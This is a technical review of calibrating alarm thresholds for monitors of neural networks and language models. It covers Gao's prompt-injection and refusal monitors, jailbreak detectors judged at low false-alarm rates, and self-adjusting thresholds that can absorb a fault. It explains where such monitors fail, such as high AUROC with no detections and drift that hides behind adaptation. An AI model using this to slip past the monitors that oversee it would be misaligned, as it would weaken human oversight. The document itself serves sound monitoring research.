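The true false-alarm rate at this threshold is unknown and varies with the calibration set. If scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1 and mean r/(m + 1), whatever the shape of the score distribution. Gao's rule takes the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this Beta distribution is within the budget. With ties, the true rate can only be lower, so the guarantee still holds.

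A counting argument gives the same result. Suppose exactly 5% of all harmless inputs score above t. A threshold set at the r-th highest calibration score is below t, and so causes too many false alarms, only if fewer than r calibration scores are above t. Each calibration score has a 5% chance of being above t. With 59 calibration scores, the obvious method would set the threshold at the third-highest, and the chance that fewer than three are above t is 43%. If the threshold is the highest score instead, the chance that it is below t is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, which is just low enough for 95% confidence.

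If even the highest calibration score gives too little confidence, no other score will do. The smallest usable calibration set therefore satisfies (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the false-alarm budget and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. This is the earlier confidence limit for an event that never occurred, solved for the sample size. At 95% confidence, a 5% budget requires 59 harmless cases.

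The formula assumes that the calibration data play no part in choosing the setting. If an engineer computes an alarm threshold for each of nine settings from the same calibration data and then picks the most attractive, the guarantee must hold for all nine at once. Dividing δ by nine, as in the Bonferroni correction, achieves this. The figures for nine settings below are new calculations:

| False-alarm budget | Harmless cases needed, one setting | Harmless cases needed, any of nine settings |
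|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 50 |
| 5% | 59 | 102 |
| 1% | 299 | 517 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,191 |

Keeping nine settings open adds about 73% to the requirement, and lowering the budget from 5% to 1% multiplies it by five. An engineer can avoid the 73% increase by choosing the setting on separate development data.

These minimums are enough to set a threshold, but it would usually be stricter than necessary. With 59 cases, the true false-alarm rate would average 1.7%, about a third of the budget, so the monitor would miss problems that a less strict threshold would catch. With 1,000 cases, the engineer could use the 39th-highest score as the threshold, and the average would rise to 3.9%.

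A weaker guarantee requires less data. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate within budget with high probability and thresholds that do so only on average over possible calibration sets. By their formula, the average guarantee needs only 19 cases for a 5% budget. With 59 cases, it allows the third-highest score as the threshold, which, as calculated above, has a 43% chance of exceeding the budget. They suggest using the high-probability guarantee when a single violation would be serious and enough data are available.

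### Scores with too few values

A calibrated threshold can be useless if many inputs share the highest score. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives an example from checking proofs of competition maths problems. A language model judged each proof 16 times, and the score was the number of votes to reject it. The researchers used 100 valid proofs to set a threshold meant to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, with 90% confidence. The threshold was the second-highest calibration score, which was 16. Rejection would have required more than 16 votes out of 16, so the method caught none of the 58 bad proofs in the test. A second method, based on votes about specific alleged errors, caught 45 of them and rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs.

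The perceptron in the 2022 experiment has the same weakness, because its images score only 0 or 1 when the activation threshold is zero and the rarity threshold is 5%. With enough calibration data, the alarm threshold for a 5% budget would be 0, so the monitor would flag every image that scores 1. Since 1.6% of correctly classified images score 1, a 1% budget would require an alarm threshold of 1, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

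### Four tests of locked thresholds

Gao tested locked thresholds on four tasks, each with a monitor that used only text, one that used only activations, and one that combined the two. The combined monitors gave these results:

| Test | What the monitor predicts | Calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / detected | 10% budget: false alarms / detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
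| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Before analysing the locked thresholds, Gao had set a requirement of at least 80% detection at both budgets. No monitor met it.

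For Models Under Pressure, the small calibration set explains some of the missed cases. With 69 harmless prompts, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest harmless score, and the monitor used only 0.7 percentage points of that budget. Activations still helped, raising detection of high-stakes prompts at this budget from 38% with text alone to 64% with the combined monitor.

In the LASR test, the monitor had to predict a refusal before Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, wrote its first word. More calibration data were available here, so the confidence guarantee reduced detection less. Without the guarantee, the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% false-alarm budget would have risen only from 72% to 75%. At the 10% budget, it would have risen from 78% to 81%, but the false-alarm rate would have been 11.4%, which is over budget. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared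 in the training data. Without them, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget was 71%, so the overlap made little difference.

AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, received a tool result containing such instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one harmless run, and as detected if it flagged at least one harmful run. Cases with both kinds of run counted towards both rates.

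One AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts. At the locked threshold for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt, and at 10% it caught four. These results are not directly comparable, because the AUROC was measured on attempts and the detection rate on cases. AUROC also compares scores across their whole range, while the threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

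Gao's primary AgentDojo monitors, by contrast, exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget. The activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Gao concludes that the two sets differed, although the agent, the monitors and the thresholds had stayed the same.

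The false-alarm rate also differed between groups of cases. At the 5% budget, the text monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all harmless cases but in 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. Every correct alarm at that budget came from a Slack case. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group would have required far more cases than Gao had.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent calibration cases, too few for either budget. By the formula above, the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee with 95% confidence is 12.2%. When there are too few cases, Gao's rule sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because reporting a false-alarm rate of 0% would make missing data look like success.

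Other researchers have used rules that can return no threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses Learn-then-Test to set thresholds for probes that predict failures of robot-control models. This procedure tests candidate thresholds against the required error rates and corrects for the number tested. It found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target.

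Gao's results show that a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, but they include no locked monitor that met its requirements. AgentDojo had only 38 harmful cases, below Gao's minimum of 40, and Gao had seen earlier results on Models Under Pressure and LASR. The four tests are also not a random sample of monitoring tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how often locked thresholds fail.

### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

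A monitor with an acceptable false-alarm rate per attempt can have an unacceptable rate per task if each task allows several attempts. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of independent attempts, just as the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of independent tests. At a rate of 5% per attempt, that chance is 23% over five attempts, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

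Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, so the false positive rate per attempt does not determine the rate per task. If each task has ten harmless attempts and the monitor flags 5% of attempts overall, the share of tasks with at least one false flag is 5% when the monitor always flags either all ten attempts at a task or none, and 50% when it never flags more than one. Collecting more attempts from the same tasks won't solve this problem.

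An engineer can deal with this by calibrating on whole tasks. Each task's score is the highest score among its harmless attempts, and the engineer applies the order-statistic rule to these task scores. This accounts for any dependence between attempts, much as the permutation test accounts for dependence between settings. But each task then counts only once towards the minimum sample size. In Gao's AgentDojo calibration data, 670 scored attempts came from 103 cases, of which 100 had a harmless attempt.

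Schirmer and colleagues used the same approach to monitor text while a language model is writing it. Their monitor checks every step and stops at the first one whose safety score is too low, so they calibrated the threshold on complete answers. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Mistral-7B solved maths problems while another model estimated whether each step was correct. Thresholds with either kind of guarantee kept false alarms within their targets. Monitors using these thresholds also flagged wrong answers earlier than more complex monitors based on sequential statistical tests, although the complex ones caught more wrong answers overall.

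Calibration can control how often a monitor raises false alarms, but it can't make a weak signal informative. The quality of the scores mattered more than the type of guarantee. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external model's estimates with Mistral's own word probabilities, detection at a false-alarm target of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

Gao points out that calibrating on complete answers may still be too narrow, because an agent can produce several answers while retrying a task. In a later reanalysis of AgentDojo, the text monitor detected 36% of harmful cases at the 5% budget when each case had one attempt, and 5% when each had ten. Part of the drop may have another cause, since the number of harmful cases also rose from 14 to 38. An engineer still has to decide what counts as one task before calibrating, and recalibrate if the agent's retry policy changes.

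### A locked threshold may be a poor one

Critics can object that locking a threshold protects against cherry-picking but not against bad luck. In Deng's study of factory images, one detector's AUROC varied by only about 0.006 across three random splits of the data. Yet at thresholds calibrated for a 10% budget, it detected between 45.5% and 87.9% of small defects, depending on the split. A researcher who ran a single locked test could have published either figure.

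Some of that variation may have come from the detector, because each split also changed the normal images that Deng used to build it. But calibration adds variation too. Deng calibrated the threshold on 150 normal images per split. With that many images, the order-statistic rule gives a true false-alarm rate that averages 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. With 1,500 images, the threshold would be less strict and more stable, with an average rate of about 8.7% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

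The guarantee holds at 95% confidence, so about one calibration set in twenty may still produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the budget, and nobody can tell which from the calibration data alone. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of Deng's detectors had false-alarm rates of 12.3%, 4.8% and 5.2% on three splits, against the same 10% budget. Repeating the split a few times and publishing the range, as Deng did, shows readers how much the result depends on which split was drawn.

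Researchers may also lock an unsuitable setting, such as a rarity threshold of 1% for the perceptron. The procedure lets them discover the problem on development data before locking anything, but they then need enough images for development, calibration and testing. There are thousands of harmless images, but CNN-shirt made only 391 errors, and dividing them would leave few for the test.

A locked test also gives no evidence about settings the researchers didn't choose. Readers still need the full grid to see whether the finding depends on the threshold, and researchers can publish that grid from the development data without weakening the test.

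### When the inputs change

The order-statistic guarantee assumes that harmless inputs in use are of the same kind as those in calibration. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the user prompts, depending on the language model.

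Chance cannot explain these rates. When a threshold is set using 200 prompts, its false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so even the lowest rate is more than four standard errors above the target. Using more curated prompts would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. Calibrating on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target, but some detectors with a high AUROC then missed most attacks of certain types.

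A change to the monitored model can have the same effect as a change in the inputs. Duan found that fine-tuning (further training on new data) often made probes less accurate, and recommends rechecking them after every such update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and setting the threshold again brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

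To correct for a change in what users write, an engineer needs recent inputs that someone has checked and found harmless, not stored prompts. If the check misses some problem inputs, their high scores will push the threshold up, and the monitor will miss more problems of the same kind. Deng advises recalibrating after any change to the detector, camera, lighting, material or production process, or when normal scores start to shift.

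### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some monitors adjust the threshold continuously and need no labels at all. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple rule of this kind:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (alarm − α).

Here "alarm" is 1 if the monitor has just raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each step without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when the monitor raises an alarm on one step in ten.

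As long as the threshold stays within a limited range, the long-run alarm rate therefore equals the target however the inputs change, so the alarm rate is poor evidence that the monitor is working. If a fault permanently raises every score by δ, the threshold eventually rises by about δ too, and the fault causes only about δ/η extra alarms in total.

Atarmla simulated this with harmless scores that had a standard deviation of 1. When a sudden fault raised scores by 4 standard deviations, the alarm rate peaked at 26%, then returned to 10% while the fault continued. A gradual fault that eventually reached 8 standard deviations never pushed the rate above 14%. With a locked threshold, the larger fault would have set off an alarm on almost every input.

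A slow fault raises the alarm rate while it is growing. If scores rise by c per step and the threshold can keep up, the alarm rate is c/η above its target. Detecting this requires the right margin of error, because the threshold adjustments make the alarm rate much steadier than it would be if alarms were independent. Over windows of 800 steps, its standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for independent alarms. When a fault raised the alarm rate by 1.6 points, a check that used the correct margin found it in all 40 simulated runs, compared with 12% for a check that assumed independent alarms.

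Tuning η cannot remove the trade-off. A larger η makes the threshold follow faster drift, including drift caused by a fault, while a smaller η leaves the alarm rate off target for longer after a legitimate change.

Atarmla also proves a limit on any monitor that must tolerate harmless drift and uses only the scores. Suppose harmless drift can move scores up or down by up to 1 point a day. If a fault adds 2 points a day while harmless drift subtracts 1, scores rise by 1 point a day, which harmless drift alone could also cause. A monitor that rarely flags such a rise when it is harmless will just as rarely flag the fault. This is a worst case, and an engineer who knows that harmless drift usually goes in one direction may be able to do better.

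The choice of threshold matters for rare co-activations because Myllyaho and colleagues consider drift detection the most promising use of them. A self-adjusting alarm threshold would gradually rise with the counts and hide the drift they are supposed to reveal. An engineer who wants to detect drift should compare new counts with a fixed baseline, and change that baseline only after someone has checked that the new inputs are harmless.

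## The case for doing without thresholds

Locking a threshold stops researchers from adjusting it after the test, but someone still has to pick it. Critics of thresholds prefer to avoid the choice by keeping a monitor's scores continuous and summarising its performance over all possible thresholds, which leaves no single threshold to cherry-pick.

A cut-off also discards information. An alarm threshold of 50 separates scores of 49 and 51 but groups 51 with 5,000. Medical statisticians have long objected to this. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help doctors but consider grouping unnecessary for statistical analysis. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* describes splitting a measurement into two groups as an extreme form of rounding, equivalent to losing a third of the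 data.

The loss can be larger for a monitor, because alarm thresholds lie far from the middle of the scores. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and drift shifts the whole curve slightly. If the threshold normally flags 5% of inputs, an engineer who tracks only the alarm rate needs about 4.5 times as many inputs to notice the shift as one who tracks the average score.

### What AUROC leaves in place

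AUROC is the usual threshold-free summary, but it removes only the last of a co-activation monitor's three thresholds. The scores still depend on the activation and rarity thresholds.

Suppose three pairs of units rarely fire together in training, whether the activation threshold is 0 or 0.1. A pair fires together when both units exceed the threshold, so only the weaker activation matters. The table shows that activation for each pair on three harmless and two problem inputs, along with the number of these pairs that fire together at each threshold.

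| Input | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Count at 0 | Count at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless B | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless C | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Problem D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Problem E | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0, the problem input has the higher count in two of the six comparisons and ties in three, so the AUROC is 3.5/6, or 0.58. At 0.1, with the same inputs and network, it has the higher count in five and ties in one, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.92. A researcher who tried nine settings could cherry-pick the highest of nine AUROCs as easily as the smallest of nine p-values.

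### Gradual scores in place of inner cut-offs

Some monitors soften the inner thresholds too. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, objected that labelling units as active or inactive discards useful detail. Their method first gives each unit a state between 0 and 1:

state = 1 / (1 + e^(−αzg)).

Here z is the unit's output, g measures how strongly that output pushes the network's answer away from an even guess across all classes, and α controls the steepness of the curve. The method then checks how common the state was in training:

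coverage = min(d, r) / r,

where d is the density of that state in the training data and r is the density that counts as fully familiar. A state that never occurred gets 0, one with half the required density gets 0.5, and any state with a density of r or more gets 1. The monitor averages the coverage over the units in each layer and adds up the layers. A low total suggests an unfamiliar input.

Coverage therefore falls gradually as a state becomes rarer, whereas a co-activation count changes abruptly at the rarity threshold. But the method treats each unit separately, so it can miss pairs of firings that are each common but rarely occur together, which are what Myllyaho and colleagues count.

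Liu and colleagues compared their method with 21 others. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method had the highest average AUROC, 94.6%, for distinguishing those photographs from four other kinds of image. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, it missed 18% of unfamiliar ones. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its AUROC was 87.0%, and it missed 40% of unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate.

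The method still has several settings. Besides α and r, an engineer must choose which layers to read, how many intervals to use when estimating the density, and the alarm threshold. Liu and colleagues varied three of these on CIFAR-10, using only the last of the network's four blocks of layers:

| Setting | Range tried | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness α | 1 to 1,000 | 54.7% | 93.2% |
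| Full-coverage density r | 0.1 to 50 | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Number of intervals | 10 to 1,000 | 89.7% | 93.2% |

The choice of layers mattered greatly on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 58.4% with the last block alone and 87.0% with all four.

The result for α partly supports the case against cut-offs. At an α of 1,000, the AUROC fell to 54.7%, little better than guessing. The curve is then almost a step, so most states are close to 0 or 1 and the method nearly reduces to classing units as active or inactive. But the result also shows that researchers can tune a gradual score just as they can tune a threshold. Liu and colleagues chose their settings on validation data and reported results on separate test data, the same safeguard used by researchers who lock a threshold.

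Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, developed a gradual score for language models. They use a sparse autoencoder and check how well it can reconstruct the model's activations from its active features. They expect an unfamiliar text to need more features, to be harder to reconstruct, or both. Their energy score adds the two signs together:

energy = (reconstruction error) / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ),

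where s is the median reconstruction error in training, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. They present the score as a combination of reconstruction error and the number of active features, but the formula also weights each feature by its strength and rarity.

With natural logarithms, a feature active on 0.9% of training examples has a weight of 4.70, and one active on 1.1% has a weight of 4.50. Under a rarity threshold of 1%, the first would count fully and the second not at all. A barely active feature adds almost nothing to the energy, so tiny activations no longer need a separate cut-off. However, they still count in full towards pᵢ. A feature that never fired in training would also have an infinite weight unless the engineer sets a limit.

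Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained on children's stories without typos. It separated clean stories from stories with typos in 20% of words with an AUROC of 0.815, and from stories with typos in 80% of words with an AUROC of 0.999. To turn the score into a decision, they set alarm thresholds at different distances above the average training score. These are some of the results for the 80% case:

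| Alarm threshold above the mean | False alarms on clean text | Typo-filled texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 29.7% | 0% |
| 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 11.4% |

The choice of threshold makes a large difference even when the AUROC is almost perfect. Suresh and colleagues add that the best threshold depends on the type and strength of the change in the inputs, which an engineer usually doesn't know in advance.

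The energy score also depends on the type of autoencoder. Suresh and colleagues used only autoencoders whose training penalises feature activity without fixing the number of active features. A "top-k" autoencoder keeps the k strongest features on every input, so counting the active features reveals little. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use top-k autoencoders and measure how closely an image's features match the average for its predicted class. Their score is continuous, but an engineer must still choose k, the layers and the alarm threshold.

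### Combining every threshold in brain imaging

Brain researchers met the same difficulty with two successive thresholds. An analysis divides a brain scan into small cubes called voxels and gives each one a statistic, such as how strongly it responds to a task. In the traditional method, a researcher picks a threshold for this statistic and groups neighbouring voxels above it into clusters, then applies a second threshold to cluster size to test whether any cluster is larger than chance would explain. A low first threshold favours broad, weak signals, and a high one favours small, strong signals. *Three-dimensional Cardiovascular Imaging-Genetics* (2017) compared five values of the first threshold on heart images and found that the method's sensitivity depended heavily on the choice.

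Smith and Nichols, in *Threshold-Free Cluster Enhancement*, proposed using every threshold at once. Their score for a voxel with statistic v is

score = ∫ e(h)^E h^H dh, from h = 0 to v,

where e(h) is the size of the cluster around the voxel at threshold h. They recommend E = 0.5 and H = 2, so the cluster's size counts through its square root and higher thresholds count more. Suppose a voxel has a statistic of 3 and belongs to a cluster of 16 voxels at thresholds up to 2, and of 4 voxels from 2 to 3. The first range contributes 4 × 8/3, or 10.7, and the second contributes 2 × 19/3, or 12.7, for a total of 23.3. The significance test works like the permutation test for nine settings, with the highest score in the brain as the maximum.

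Smith and Nichols acknowledge that E and H are also choices. They picked the values mainly from simulations and hoped that everyone could then use the same ones, which had never been possible with the cluster threshold. Keeping the standard values is an advantage because it gives a researcher less freedom to search for a good result. But software added another choice, because the widely used FSL package replaces the integral with a sum over 100 thresholds, as Chen, Weeda and colleagues (2026) note in *eTFCE*. When they calculated the integral exactly, the results changed little, and mostly for voxels close to the limit of significance.

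An engineer could treat the rarity threshold similarly, by adding up the counts at every threshold from 0 to some maximum R. Each active pair with a rate p below R would then get a weight of R − p. With R at 5%, a pair with a rate of 1% would get a weight of 4 percentage points and a pair at 4.9% a weight of 0.1, so a pair's weight would fall gradually to zero as its rate approached R. The engineer would still have to choose R and how much each threshold counts. If the thresholds were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the weight would be log(R/p). With R at 100%, that is almost the same as the energy score's weight for a rare feature.

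### What AUROC averages over

AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally, including many that no engineer would accept. A monitor that detects nothing at false-alarm rates below 5% and everything at higher rates has an AUROC of 0.95.

One remedy is to measure the area only up to some maximum false-alarm rate. Smith and Nichols did this when they tested their own method, stopping at 5% because they had no interest in performance beyond that. But *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) argues that the maximum is itself a subjective cut-off that someone must choose in advance.

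A deeper objection concerns the costs of different errors. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give each false alarm a cost of c and each missed problem a cost of 1 − c. If a monitor's scores are accurate probabilities, the best alarm threshold equals c. Building on work by the statistician David Hand, they show that

AUROC = 1 − (average cost) / (2π(1 − π)),

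where π is the share of problem inputs and the average runs over values of c drawn from the monitor's own scores. A monitor with most scores near 0.02 is therefore judged mainly as if missing a problem were 49 times as bad as a false alarm. For one with most scores near 0.2, the ratio is 4. The costs should depend on how people will use the monitor, not on the scores it happens to produce. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) describes AUROC as incoherent for this purpose, when each decision depends only on an input's own score and a threshold.

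Flores and colleagues still recommend AUROC when people can act on only a limited number of cases and don't yet know how many. When each case is decided separately and the losses from errors are uncertain, they prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). It is equivalent to averaging the loss with equal weight on every value of c, however the scores are distributed. They also derive a version restricted to a plausible range of c. An engineer would have to convert a count of rare co-activations into a probability before using either version.

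### Jailbreak detectors at low false-alarm rates

Tehabsim and colleagues provide a direct test of how well AUROC predicts useful detection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They ran four detectors that read a model's internal values on four language models, against twelve families of jailbreak. They set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 1% on prompts from real users, and measured false alarms on 500 other such prompts. The table shows which detector came first by each measure, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

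| Language model | Highest AUROC | Most detected, 5% budget | Most detected, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Linear probe (0.950) | Linear probe (70.5%) | Linear probe (36.3%) |
| Llama-3 | MTK (0.962) | MTK (74.2%) | Linear probe (41.6%) |
| Mistral | MTK (0.943) | MTK (60.8%) | Linear probe (28.6%) |
| Vicuna | HiddenDetect (0.930) | MTK (55.4%) | MTK (36.9%) |

The detector with the highest AUROC also caught the most jailbreaks on three of the four models at the 5% budget, but on only one at the 1% budget. In 24 pairwise comparisons of detectors across the four models, the one with the higher AUROC also caught more jailbreaks in 21 at 5% and in 17 at 1%. AUROC was therefore a fair guide to detection at the 5% budget but a weak one at 1%.

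Some of the disagreement at 1% may be chance, because 1% of 500 prompts is only five false alarms. MTK's actual false-alarm rate on Vicuna was 2.0%, which helped it. But on Llama-3, the linear probe detected more than twice as many jailbreaks as MTK (41.6% against 17.4%) with fewer false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of detectors, since they had to adapt two of the methods. The adaptations matter less when comparing a method's AUROC with its detection rate, because both come from the same scores.

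A simple text filter that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is gives a more extreme example. On Llama-2 its AUROC was only 0.574, compared with 0.935 for MTK, yet at the 1% budget it detected 17.1% of jailbreaks and MTK detected 12.5%. The filter caught every prompt in one family of jailbreaks, which adds strange strings of characters to a request. A monitor that reliably catches one kind of attack can be useful even if it ranks the others poorly.

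MTK had the opposite problem with that family. On Llama-3 it had an AUROC of 0.918 for the family but detected only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% budget. This can happen when attacks score higher than about nine in ten harmless prompts but still fall just below the threshold. On Llama-2, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased MTK's detection of the same family from 11.4% to 100%. The gap also occurs outside jailbreaks, as with Gao's AgentDojo monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected nothing at a 5% budget.

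AUROC also did not predict whether a threshold would carry over to real users' prompts. On Mistral, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on curated prompts, MTK flagged 27.2% of harmless user prompts despite having the highest AUROC. HiddenDetect, which had the lowest AUROC (0.626), flagged 2.6%.

AUROC does not prevent selection either. MTK's published code uses a fixed random seed for each language model, and the seed affects the reference prompts, among other things. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the code with about 50 seeds per model. The published seed ranked second by average AUROC on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. They do not speculate about the reason, but recommend reporting results for several sets of reference prompts.

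### Comparing monitors and running one

Continuous scores work well for comparing monitors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses AUROC to compare probes that detect faulty tool calls by language models, because models make these errors at different rates and AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. A researcher can also use AUROC to check whether a score contains any signal before anyone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable.

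Someone who has to act on the scores also needs to know how well they work at a particular threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors of unusual situations in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main threshold-free measure and separately reports errors at a working threshold and the delay before an alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC for measuring how well a model separates patients, and plots of the model's net benefit at medically relevant thresholds for judging whether it would help.

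A team can avoid a fixed alarm threshold by reviewing, say, the 20 highest-scoring inputs each day. This suits a team with limited time, but the number 20 is itself a cutoff, and the team will review 20 inputs whether the day has no problems or 500. Similarly, an engineer can detect drift by tracking the average number of rare co-activations without flagging any single input, but still has to decide how large a rise justifies an investigation.

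## How much threshold choice changes results in other monitors

In the 2022 co-activation experiment, the gap between groups varied widely with the threshold, and two of the networks needed opposite rarity thresholds. This suggests that a good setting may not carry over to other networks or inputs. The experiment covered only four small networks, but other researchers have varied similar thresholds in other monitors, in software tests for neural networks, and in studies of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

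### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* to measure how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units.

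They also described a hypothetical mistake that resembles a rare co-activation. A picture of a clown strongly activates both a unit for noses and a unit for red things, and the network misclassifies the clown as a car. Ordinary test sets contain few red noses, so testers would probably miss the error.

Raising the threshold can only reduce coverage or leave it unchanged, because a unit that exceeds a high threshold also exceeds every lower one. Pei and colleagues found that the effect was large. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, and a tester can raise coverage by lowering the threshold instead of writing better tests.

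In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected to using one threshold for every unit because units differ in their typical outputs. Suppose one unit's output ranges from 0 to 0.4 and another's from 0 to 20. With a threshold of 0.5, the first unit never counts as active, while the second does whenever its output exceeds 2.5% of its maximum.

Their alternative records each unit's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and measures the share of sections that the test inputs reach. Outputs outside the range count separately as corner cases. This removes the shared threshold but requires choosing k. If a unit's range is 0 to 8 and two test inputs produce outputs of 1.5 and 5.5, coverage is 100% with two sections, 50% with four and 25% with eight.

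### How much mismatch to tolerate

The monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 uses a different kind of cut-off, called the tolerance. This is the number of units that can differ from the nearest recorded on/off pattern without triggering an alarm. Raising the tolerance by one admits many more patterns. With 40 units, each recorded pattern has 40 neighbours that differ in one unit and another 780 that differ in two.

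The tolerance was varied on two networks. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its monitor watched a layer of 40 units. The other classified German traffic signs, but its monitor covered only the stop sign class and watched 21 of the 84 units in one layer.

| Network | Tolerance | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
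| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At zero tolerance, the traffic-sign monitor flagged almost a third of the images, although the network's overall error rate was only 3.27%. Cheng and colleagues concluded that this setting was too strict and highlighted a tolerance of 2 for digits and 3 for signs, where the monitors raised few alarms and a larger share of them were correct.

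The table leaves out how many errors each setting missed, but one can work this out for the digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images in a set of 10,000, the size of MNIST's test set:

| Tolerance (digits) | Errors caught, of 119 | Detection rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 69% | 684 | 6.9% |
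| 1 | 44 | 37% | 157 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 19 | 16% | 41 | 0.4% |

At the highlighted tolerance, the monitor raises few alarms and those alarms are fairly reliable, but it misses 84% of the errors. At zero tolerance, it catches more than four times as many errors but raises almost 17 times as many false alarms.

The same increase worked much better for the traffic signs. The percentages fit a set of 240 images, or a multiple of 240. If there were 240, the monitor caught 8 errors at zero tolerance and 6 at a tolerance of 3, while false alarms fell from 71 to 5. Eight errors are too few to give a precise rate, but the contrast with the digits is clear. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 2 made the digit monitor miss three-quarters of the errors it had caught, while the sign monitor missed only one in eight.

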